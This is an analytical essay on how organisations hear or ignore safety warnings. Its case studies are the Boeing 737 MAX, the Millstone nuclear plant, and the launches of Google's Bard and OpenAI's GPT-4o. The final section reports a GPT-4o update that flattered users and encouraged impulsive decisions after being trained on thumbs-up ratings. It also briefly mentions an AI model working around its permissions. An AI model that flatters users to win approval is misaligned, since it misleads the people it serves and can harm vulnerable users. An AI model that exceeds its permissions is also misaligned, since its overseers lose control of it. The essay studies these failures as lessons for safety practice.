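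Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the plane's electronics to save money. It gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule, and gave an award to the technical pilots who had helped develop training that did not require a simulator.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes that Boeing was under financial pressure. Boeing's annual profit rose from about $3.3 billion at the MAX's launch to just over $5 billion at its first flight, and the schedule depended on the engine's development rather than Boeing's own work. This is a good argument against the idea that Boeing cut corners to survive. But a profitable company can still be desperate not to lose customers to a rival, and the training promise limited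 what engineers could add no matter how much time they had.

### What MCAS did

The MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which it meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

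This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The same aircraft had malfunctioned the day before, when an extra pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the step that had saved the plane, so the next crew did not know about it. They could not look up MCAS either, because Boeing had removed it from the manual with the FAA's approval.

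### Doubts that colleagues and managers heard

In December 2015 an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf, asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speeds without repeating its analysis of possible failures. It later delivered the MAX with MCAS relying on one sensor.

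That June, MCAS worked against the pilot during a test flight. A representative raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot who fought the software might gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim. The crews of both planes that later crashed struggled with this problem.

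Some of these concerns were questions to colleagues, who could settle them with a reassuring answer. The committee found that the representative had not told the FAA about the concerns from the test flight. Teal, who approved the March 2016 redesign, said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He relied on the engineers' advice, although none of them formally reported to him.

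In 2013 an engineer suggested synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed to compare with the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint about the rejection in 2019, after the crashes. Ewbank did not claim that the system would certainly have prevented the crashes. Boeing replied that it considered employees' complaints thoroughly.

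Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, raised production concerns with the general manager of the 737 programme. In June 2018 Pierson wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off", and at a meeting five weeks later said that the military would have paused production. By Pierson's account, the manager answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing output. Pausing the factory would not have corrected the design of MCAS, so the crashes alone do not prove Pierson right about production.

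### What the regulator did not hear

A Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents.

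In August 2017 Boeing found that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce the larger 737-10. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety. It drafted a notice to airlines but did not send it, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA did not certify the 737-10 until October 2026, according to Boeing (2026).

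The company kept the information from the regulator, and these representatives went along with it. They had not necessarily hidden anything from their managers, who in some cases already knew. Not every instance broke FAA rules, so some representatives may have seen nothing to escalate.

Others may have been afraid to report pressure. Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", while 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The results do not show how many of the worried respondents worked on MCAS, or whether those who did not reply were more or less afraid.

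FAA staff gave similar answers in a draft survey from 2020. Of those who responded, 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. The FAA has no competitors, so employees can be afraid to report concerns even without a culture of winning. But many respondents thought their leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals, so some competitive pressure may have reached them indirectly.

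Boeing's staff were blunter in private. In messages made public in January 2020, one employee told another that the MAX was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Boeing apologised for the messages and called them completely unacceptable.

Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, supported the company's goal of avoiding a simulator requirement. When colleagues discussed the chance of one in 2017, he wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and later that year he boasted of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$". A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

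### Did the 1997 merger change Boeing?

A common explanation for Boeing's failures on the 737 MAX is its 1997 merger with its competitor McDonnell Douglas, after which financial managers supposedly displaced engineers. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that costs and schedules had slowly come to matter more than technical quality. Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing.

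But the employees who contacted the committee did so after two crashes, when those who had noticed no change had less reason to come forward. Stonecipher's remark is evidence of what he intended but doesn't establish how far he succeeded. Choosing new engines over a new aircraft did not require a merger, since Airbus had made the same choice first. Boeing's engineers were still raising technical doubts nearly twenty years after the merger.

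The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024, provides more specific evidence. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, well before the merger, human factors specialists, who study how people use machines, worked closely with its pilots and engineers. These specialists later lost influence through reorganisation, downsizing and the 2001 move of headquarters from Seattle to Chicago. Their loss of influence matters because Boeing misjudged how pilots would react to MCAS. The evidence fits a gradual loss of influence by some technical staff better than the replacement of one culture by another.

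### The door plug and the whistleblowers of 2024

On 5 January 2024 a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Everyone survived. Value The Markets' *Experts say Boeing's steps to improve safety culture have helped* reports investigators' preliminary finding that bolts were missing after repairs at the Renton factory. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for not giving factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA's oversight. Workers had removed the plug without creating the required record, so inspectors did not know there was anything to check.

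Other employees said they had suffered for reporting problems. Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that managers had ignored repeated warnings about gaps in the body of another Boeing airliner, the 787. He said they had told him to be quiet and transferred him. Boeing rejected the claims about the plane's safety and said it prohibited retaliation.

John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, had also accused the company of retaliation, which it denied. He died in March 2024 while giving evidence in the case, and police concluded that it was suicide. Even disputed cases like these can influence colleagues, who judge the risk of speaking up partly by what they think happened to others.

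### What leaders said and what staff believed

Congress had ordered the expert panel's review after the two crashes. The panel examined seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing promoted three habits, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. Boeing's policy had called safety its "top priority", yet product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

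Boeing launched a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019. Employees doubted that it was really anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers. The panel thought this might work but could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these problems. Some employees hesitated to report because the managers who set their pay and promotions might also investigate their reports. Those who used the formal channels did not always learn what had happened to their reports, so they had little evidence that reporting made a difference.

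Boeing had moved its authorised representatives under separate management, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish them through pay or through the rankings used to decide temporary lay-offs. Some representatives said they had been reassigned without requesting it. The panel gave few figures for how common these experiences were. Some interviewees also said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

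According to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*, Boeing replied that it had taken "important steps" to encourage staff to share their views, but had more to do. Senator Cantwell's office (2024) noted that the FAA had shortened Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days. In the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and promised to track each one.

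### More reports, and what they may mean

Staff have since used Speak Up much more, submitting over 500% more reports in the first two months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives a rise of 220% for 2024 as a whole. Reports nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which Boeing attributes to growing trust. Most of that growth came in 2024, the year of the door-plug blowout.

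A rise in reports can be a good sign because, as in Edmondson's hospital units, people may be reporting problems they used to keep to themselves. Boeing had made Speak Up more confidential at the request of staff, and the International Federation of Airworthiness notes that reports then increased. But the initial surge came before Boeing had time to act on the panel's advice. AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asks whether the surge reflected a change of culture or just alarm about the accident.

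Employees may also have started using Speak Up for concerns they would previously have taken to managers. If they raised 100 concerns a year, 90 with managers and 10 through Speak Up, moving 30 from managers to Speak Up would quadruple its total without anyone raising an extra concern. That shift could still be useful if Speak Up keeps better records than the managers did. To tell whether staff have become more candid, Boeing would also need to count the concerns raised with managers.

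Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79% of employees in its latest staff survey are proud to work there, up 12 percentage points from the previous survey. This does not settle whether they are willing to raise safety concerns, because employees can be proud of a company and still keep quiet about its faults. In *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026), Boeing described its culture as "still a work in progress".

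Prosecutors agreed in May 2025 not to pursue the criminal case over the crashes, in return for commitments that included more spending on compliance. Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* notes that the deal did not require an independent monitor. A judge dismissed the case that November.

Boeing's production is rising again. Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) reports that safety chief Don Ruhmann warned in November against relying only on dashboards and reports, because difficult information usually comes up first on the factory floor. He said employees would keep coming forward if they felt heard, respected and protected. The day before, Boeing's commercial division had announced it would cut 5% of its workforce. The cuts could make staff more cautious about upsetting the managers who rank them.

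## Millstone: a nuclear plant ordered to repair its speak-up culture

After the door-plug accident, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write an action plan, and Boeing kept building aircraft. Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, had a much stronger incentive to change in 1996. All three of Millstone's reactors were shut, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would not let any of them restart until the company had a working plan for staff to report safety concerns without fear of retaliation.

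### George Galatis and the fuel pool

When a reactor stops for refuelling, workers move used fuel from its core into a pool of water. The fuel still gives off heat, though less each day, so moving it too soon can overload the pool's cooling system. The safety report for Millstone's Unit 1 assumed that workers would wait 150 hours before moving part of the core and 250 hours before moving all of it.

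In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast, needed to know how much heat the pool received so he could order a part for its cooling system. According to the 1996 TIME cover story *Nuclear Warriors*, he found that the plant was putting nearly three times as much heat into the pool as anyone had analysed. Colleagues assured him that an analysis existed but could not produce it. He described the problem in a June memo, and the company did not act on it for three months.

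Galatis then raised the problem with a vice president, the head of the nuclear group and the company's president. Northeast set up two task forces and called in three outside reviewers in turn, all of whom agreed with him. The third, a retired NRC official, first questioned Galatis about his motives but later suggested that the company reward him. Managers still did not modify the cooling system, though in spring 1994 they had workers move the fuel in stages.

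Eric DeBarba, the vice president, told TIME that these were "legitimate professional differences of opinion". He thought Galatis's calculations were too cautious, and said he knew from experience that there was no problem. NASA's managers had been similarly reassured by shuttles that returned safely.

Galatis reported the matter to the NRC in April 1994. His performance rating fell, the company sent his personnel file to its lawyers, and he said people went silent when he walked into meetings. DeBarba said he was unaware of any harassment. George Betancourt, a fuel specialist who supported Galatis, gave evidence to an NRC inspector in July 1995. Less than a week later, Betancourt said, a human resources officer complained that he was not a "team player" and went over the company's rules on dismissal. The officer called Betancourt's account "slanted".

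The NRC did not listen well either. Galatis waited months for a response, and then an investigator discussed his charges with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called inadvertent. TIME also reported that NRC officials had known since at least 1987 that Northeast was moving Unit 1's whole core.

In August 1995 Galatis and a campaign group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to refuse Northeast permission to make this practice routine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* cites one federal official as saying this might be the first time a utility employee had sought government help to close a plant he helped to oversee. The NRC inspected the company's new safeguards and granted permission in November, the day after a public meeting near the plant.

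The NRC later upheld much of Galatis's case. Its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) found that between 1974 and 1991, workers at Unit 1 had started moving the full core too early in ten refuelling outages. In seven of them, they had waited less than 150 hours. The NRC called this "careless disregard" of its requirements and said the company had twice given it incomplete information.

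But the pool never exceeded its temperature limit, because operators also used a second cooling system, although they had no approved procedure for doing so. The NRC did not penalise Northeast for routinely moving the whole core, a practice the agency encouraged as a way to reduce other risks. Galatis was right that the plant had not analysed what it was doing, but the plant had not come as close to an accident as the petition might suggest.

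### Pressure for output

Moving fuel sooner could help to shorten an outage, during which a reactor earns nothing, though the NRC's notice gives no motive for the early starts. TIME reported that Northeast's bonus system favoured employees who did not raise costly safety issues. The company said it had a second set of bonuses for those who did, though Galatis never got one. A senior vice president said the company's reactors would survive only "if we start running them like a business". Northeast planned to cut its nuclear workforce of 3,000 by a third over five years, which its chief executive said would not undermine safety.

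This pressure for output at low cost was close to a culture of winning, since a production bonus can make warnings as unwelcome as a launch date can. But nobody at Millstone seems to have been trying to beat a named rival or to be first.

A 1996 internal document reported that 38% of employees did not trust managers enough to raise concerns willingly, and attributed this to a "shoot the messenger" attitude. Over the previous few years, about two dozen Millstone employees had said that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns. The NRC had fined Northeast in two of those cases.

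### What the NRC ordered in 1996

Northeast itself had shut Unit 1 for refuelling in November 1995 and the other two reactors in early 1996 after finding faults in safety equipment. In June 1996 the NRC placed all three in a category of plants that cannot restart without a vote of its commissioners. In August it ordered an independent check of the plant's design, and in October it addressed how managers treated staff.

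The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) drew on Northeast's own reviews, which had found since 1991 that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns rather than reward them. Northeast already knew about the problem, so another internal survey would have added little. Staff had been taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which the agency saw as a sign that Northeast's own system for handling concerns did not work.

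The order required Northeast to have a plan for resolving employees' concerns and protecting those who raised them. Northeast also had to pay for an independent overseer, subject to the NRC's approval. The overseer's staff could go anywhere on the site and had never worked on the activities they would be checking. The overseer had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften a finding before the regulator saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation, and the oversight would last until the NRC was satisfied.

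Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants. Their contract barred them from other work for the company for a year after the order ended, so they would have less reason to flatter Northeast in the hope of more work.

### The safety conscious work environment

The NRC wanted Millstone to have what it calls a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and with the NRC, without fear of retaliation. Managers review those concerns promptly, rank them by importance to safety, resolve them properly and tell the employee what happened. This standard requires more than psychological safety, because a workplace where people speak freely but never get an answer does not meet it.

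The NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) describes how Millstone's version worked. An employee concerns programme took reports from anyone who did not want to go through their manager. Its staff recorded each concern in terms the employee agreed with, ranked it and investigated it, while keeping the employee's identity confidential. Northeast increased the programme's staff from three or four people to about 25. A separate panel of employees monitored the programme and regularly surveyed about 300 colleagues.

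An executive review board examined dismissals, demotions, suspensions and written reprimands, including those of contractors, before they took effect. It asked whether each action might be retaliation and whether, even if justified, it might scare other people into silence. A justified dismissal could do so because colleagues usually know only that someone who complained is no longer there.

Supervisors and managers took courses on the law against retaliation and on responding to concerns. Their staff then rated them on a scale of 1 to 8, and anyone who scored below 4 had to improve. Employees could also take concerns to the NRC without first raising them with the company.

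Northeast created the review board only after making new mistakes. In the summer of 1997, with the new plan under way, managers took action against two contractors who worked on valves, then reversed it as inappropriate. The NRC gave the company credit for admitting the error. But managers had made it while the regulator and an outside overseer were watching them, which showed that training and a written policy were not enough.

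### Testing whether people would speak

Northeast wrote four criteria for restarting a reactor, and Little Harbor judged the company against them using 12 signs of a strong safety culture. It graded each sign on a five-step scale from red to green, and either of the two lowest grades meant the plant was not ready.

| Criterion for restart | Some of the evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees are willing to raise concerns | Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in 1997 and 298 in 1998 | The first result did not separate telling the company from telling the NRC |
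| Managers resolve concerns effectively | Average ratings of managers rose from 4.71 to 5.80 in a year | Employees rated managers while the company was trying to restart |
| The concerns programme works | The NRC read 18 case files, and 88% of users contacted by early 1998 would use it again | The NRC confirmed completed repairs or changes in only two of the cases |
| Managers find and fix troubled work groups | The number of listed problem areas fell from 33 to nine | The company stopped listing problems that it caught early |

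Little Harbor told the commissioners in August 1997 that 100% of the workers it had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, objected that the figure implied workers would take concerns to the company. William Travers (1997), who led the NRC's work on Millstone, confirmed that it included employees who might go to the NRC instead, so it could have included workers who were too frightened to tell a manager.

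The counts of actual reports are more informative. Employees and contractors took 96 concerns to the company's programme in 1996 and 199 in 1997. By April 1998, investigators had upheld about 55% of each year's total, so the increase does not seem to have come from trivial complaints. Allegations to the NRC barely changed, rising from 71 to 74, though the 1997 figure was the highest for any American nuclear site that year.

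At Boeing, a rise in Speak Up reports might have meant only that staff were switching from one channel to another. Millstone's extra reports probably did not come from people who would otherwise have gone to the NRC, since the number who went to the NRC did not fall. Some may still have been concerns that employees would once have taken to their managers.

### The restarts and the disagreement

The commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart in June 1998. It restarted in July, and Little Harbor's oversight continued. By January 1999 the NRC's staff wanted to end the compulsory oversight, although the NRC's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999) acknowledged "some fragility" in the new arrangements. It also noted that enforcement over the 1997 valve case was still pending, and that the agency did not expect to act on it until the commissioners had considered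 ending the order.

Northeast told the commissioners that 84.7% of respondents to a December 1998 survey thought the site had a healthy environment for raising concerns, which leaves about one in seven who did not say so. The company was also merging departments and cutting the number of managers from 126 to about 58, which had already prompted about ten concerns. Its chief nuclear officer considered the new processes effective but cumbersome.

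Some people distrusted the good results. In 1997 Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC) had reported that some employees were still uncomfortable taking safety concerns to managers. NRC chairman Shirley Jackson acknowledged at the *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999) that critics accused the agency of trying to "whitewash" the harassment of staff. The NRC's inspector general had just raised potentially significant issues about how the agency handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and Jackson had asked for corrective action.

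The commissioners ended the order in early 1999. Northeast kept Little Harbor for periodic audits, which meant dropping the one-year ban on hiring the consultants again. The NRC's staff thought the consultants had been suitably critical, but auditors have less reason to criticize a company they hope will rehire them. Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

The evidence suggests that the speak-up culture had improved by the time the reactors restarted, but it cannot show which measure caused the improvement. Northeast had also replaced almost its entire management, and the new managers might have eased tensions at the site without a review board. Employees had a stake in restarting the reactors too, which may have led some to rate the company more favorably in surveys.

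Later evidence is thinner. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council's *Annual Report* (2018) acknowledged improvements in safety culture under a later owner, Dominion. In an article in The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), a Dominion representative said the plant still had an employee concerns programme and that staff could go directly to the NRC. This statement shows that the channels survived for more than twenty years, but not how freely people used them.

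### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches (15 cm) of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the pressurised coolant. Nobody was hurt. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier outages and had come to accept them, a clear case of normalisation of deviance. After an inquiry, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that regulations required.

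Since May 1996, the NRC had expected every American nuclear plant to maintain a safety conscious work environment, but stating that expectation did not prevent the failure.

The regulator had also hesitated. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that the agency's inspector general found NRC staff had let the operator delay inspecting the lid's nozzles for about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost it. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised the inspector general's report. If the inspector general was right, pressure to keep the plant running had influenced the regulators who were supposed to resist it.

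After Millstone, the NRC (1997) looked for better ways to use employees' allegations as one sign of the work environment at other plants. A sudden rise in allegations can draw inspectors to a troubled site, but a low count may only mean that employees are not speaking up, as in Edmondson's hospital units.

### What made the remedy possible

Millstone changed under unusual pressure. John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka of MIT studied the plant for several years, and their paper *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* lists an "unprecedented regulatory fiat" among the forces needed to change it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast. The NRC's 1997 fine of $2.1 million, then a record, was small by comparison. While the reactors were shut, managers who cared only about output had a reason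 to listen to staff, because the plant could not sell electricity until they did.

The hazard was also well understood. Galatis could compare what the plant did with written limits of 150 and 250 hours, and other engineers could check his calculations. He still needed more than three years and a public petition to get a full investigation. An engineer who sees an AI model work around its permissions may have no agreed limit to cite, so a manager can more easily treat the warning as opinion.

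Northeast lost money by waiting, but it was not racing other companies. Other nuclear companies lent it managers for the recovery, and staff from one of them, GPU Nuclear, assessed its concerns programme. A company in a close contest would be unlikely to get such help, and a regulator that stopped only one competitor would give the others time to get ahead.

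## Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4o: launches over testers' doubts

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, although two of its reviewers had recommended blocking it. OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024 after safety tests that staff complained were rushed. In April 2025 it shipped an update to GPT-4o that felt wrong to some of its expert testers. Both companies have since replaced these models, but the launches are unusually well documented examples of competing companies releasing products despite doubts among their staff and testers.

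### Bard and the "code red"

Google had chatbots before ChatGPT. According to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report from April 2023, Google announced one called Meena in 2020 but thought it too risky to release. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes how executives repeatedly refused researchers who pushed for a public demonstration of a Google chatbot. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". To explain why Google had been slow, product staff tended to cite its public commitment to ethics.

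Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who directed the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, later told her staff that Walker had said at the meeting, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." If he put it that way, he was inviting concerns while signalling that they would not stop a release.

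Google asked employees to test Bard before its launch. Their comments appear in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee posted a note to an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

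The two reviewers, who worked for Gennai, had a more formal way to raise concerns than a message group. In March they submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. A former senior employee later gave a similar account in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, but may have been one of the Times' sources.

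Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, listed further risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They chose a limited launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Under the safety listening research described earlier, leaders who decline to act on a concern for a reason still count as engaged. But Google's leaders could decline the recommendation only if they knew about it, and they could not have learned from a longer list of risks that the people who compiled it wanted to stop the launch.

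Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile and that the company had told them not to get in the way. Other employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. The testers had good reason to call Bard's answers wrong, but neither investigation reported harm to anyone who followed them. A limited launch with warnings may have been defensible.

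Google has since renamed Bard as Gemini. In 2025, critics complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published one. The delay left outsiders unable to judge the tests, though it does not show that the tests were poor.

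### A week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which covered catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if it rated the risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards.

Three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. According to the Post's July 2024 report, which the Sun Journal carried, testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

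A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, defended the tests. He said a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". In April he and OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and arranged to have human evaluators ready in several cities. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

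The fallback plan is a good answer to the complaint about the party, because OpenAI could keep its date and still use the test results to choose which version to launch. But the plan depended on testers being able to find a problem within a week. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, testers have a 39% chance of seeing it in 500 conversations and a 95% chance in 3,000. OpenAI had also warned its safety advisers that they would have little time to analyse the results.

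Staff expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, and the Post did not identify a hazard that they missed. Staff objected to how OpenAI treated its safety process, so the case is weaker evidence than Bard's of what happens when testers think a product is dangerous. The team member said that he and his colleagues had decided, "Let's not do it again," so the complaint had some effect, though only after the launch.

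In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake. Another researcher considered the change reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to evaluate before a model is in use. Just over a week later, OpenAI released an update with a different fault that its tests were also poorly equipped to catch.

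### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later published a review of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

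OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, including correctness and safety. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Some staff had warned earlier that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe, according to ziyunli's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*.

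Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute this impression, so it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

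*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that, according to employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its review, however, that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

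Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem plainly among themselves but gave the decision-makers a vaguer warning. The company may also have understated what it heard. The wording matters because a manager who is told that the model flatters people can ask for examples and count them, but has little to look for if told that it feels slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot explain most of this harm, because it was available for only a few days and the problems continued through the spring and summer. OpenAI had gone back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

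### Why the hunch lost to the numbers

People give extra weight to information expressed as numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which about 23,000 participants chose between options with different advantages. The researchers varied which advantage they expressed as a number, and participants tended to favour the option that did better on that measure. At OpenAI, measurements supported the launch, and the case against it rested on a feeling.

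The measurements were also misleading. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. An A/B test of which version people like can therefore favour a model because it is sycophantic.

Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead a manager. Say that 20% of updates are too flattering, and that users prefer the new version in 90% of those cases and in 60% of others. Then a good A/B result raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 20% to 27%. Say also that testers sense something wrong with half of the flattering updates and a tenth of the others, whatever the A/B result. If users like an update and testers doubt it, the chance that it is too flattering is

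(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.65

Here the A/B result slightly strengthens the testers' case, so a manager would be wrong to dismiss them because of it.

Given time, testers can often check a hunch by measuring it. They could write a few hundred prompts that invite flattery, run them on the old and new versions, and compare the results. "It feels off" is a good reason to spend a week doing this if the release date can move. When the date is fixed, the manager has to choose between measurements that are already finished and a suspicion the testers haven't had time to check. The testers then have to prove there is a problem, instead of the company having to show there isn't one. The Thiokol engineers were in a similar position when they could not quantify their worry about the cold.

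A manager who launches on good results can also cite them if something goes wrong, while one who delays on a hunch may never be able to show that the delay prevented anything. Of the many signals available before a release, the AI newsletter Interconnects wrote, "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" Competition makes delay look even worse. In 2023 the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues in an email that worrying about things the company could fix later was an "absolutely fatal error", because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run.

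A deadline may not have been the problem when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The company had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and neither its review nor the Times investigation describes a deadline. But the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, and the update did well on the daily measure. The wish to win users could therefore influence the decision to release it without anyone mentioning a rival.

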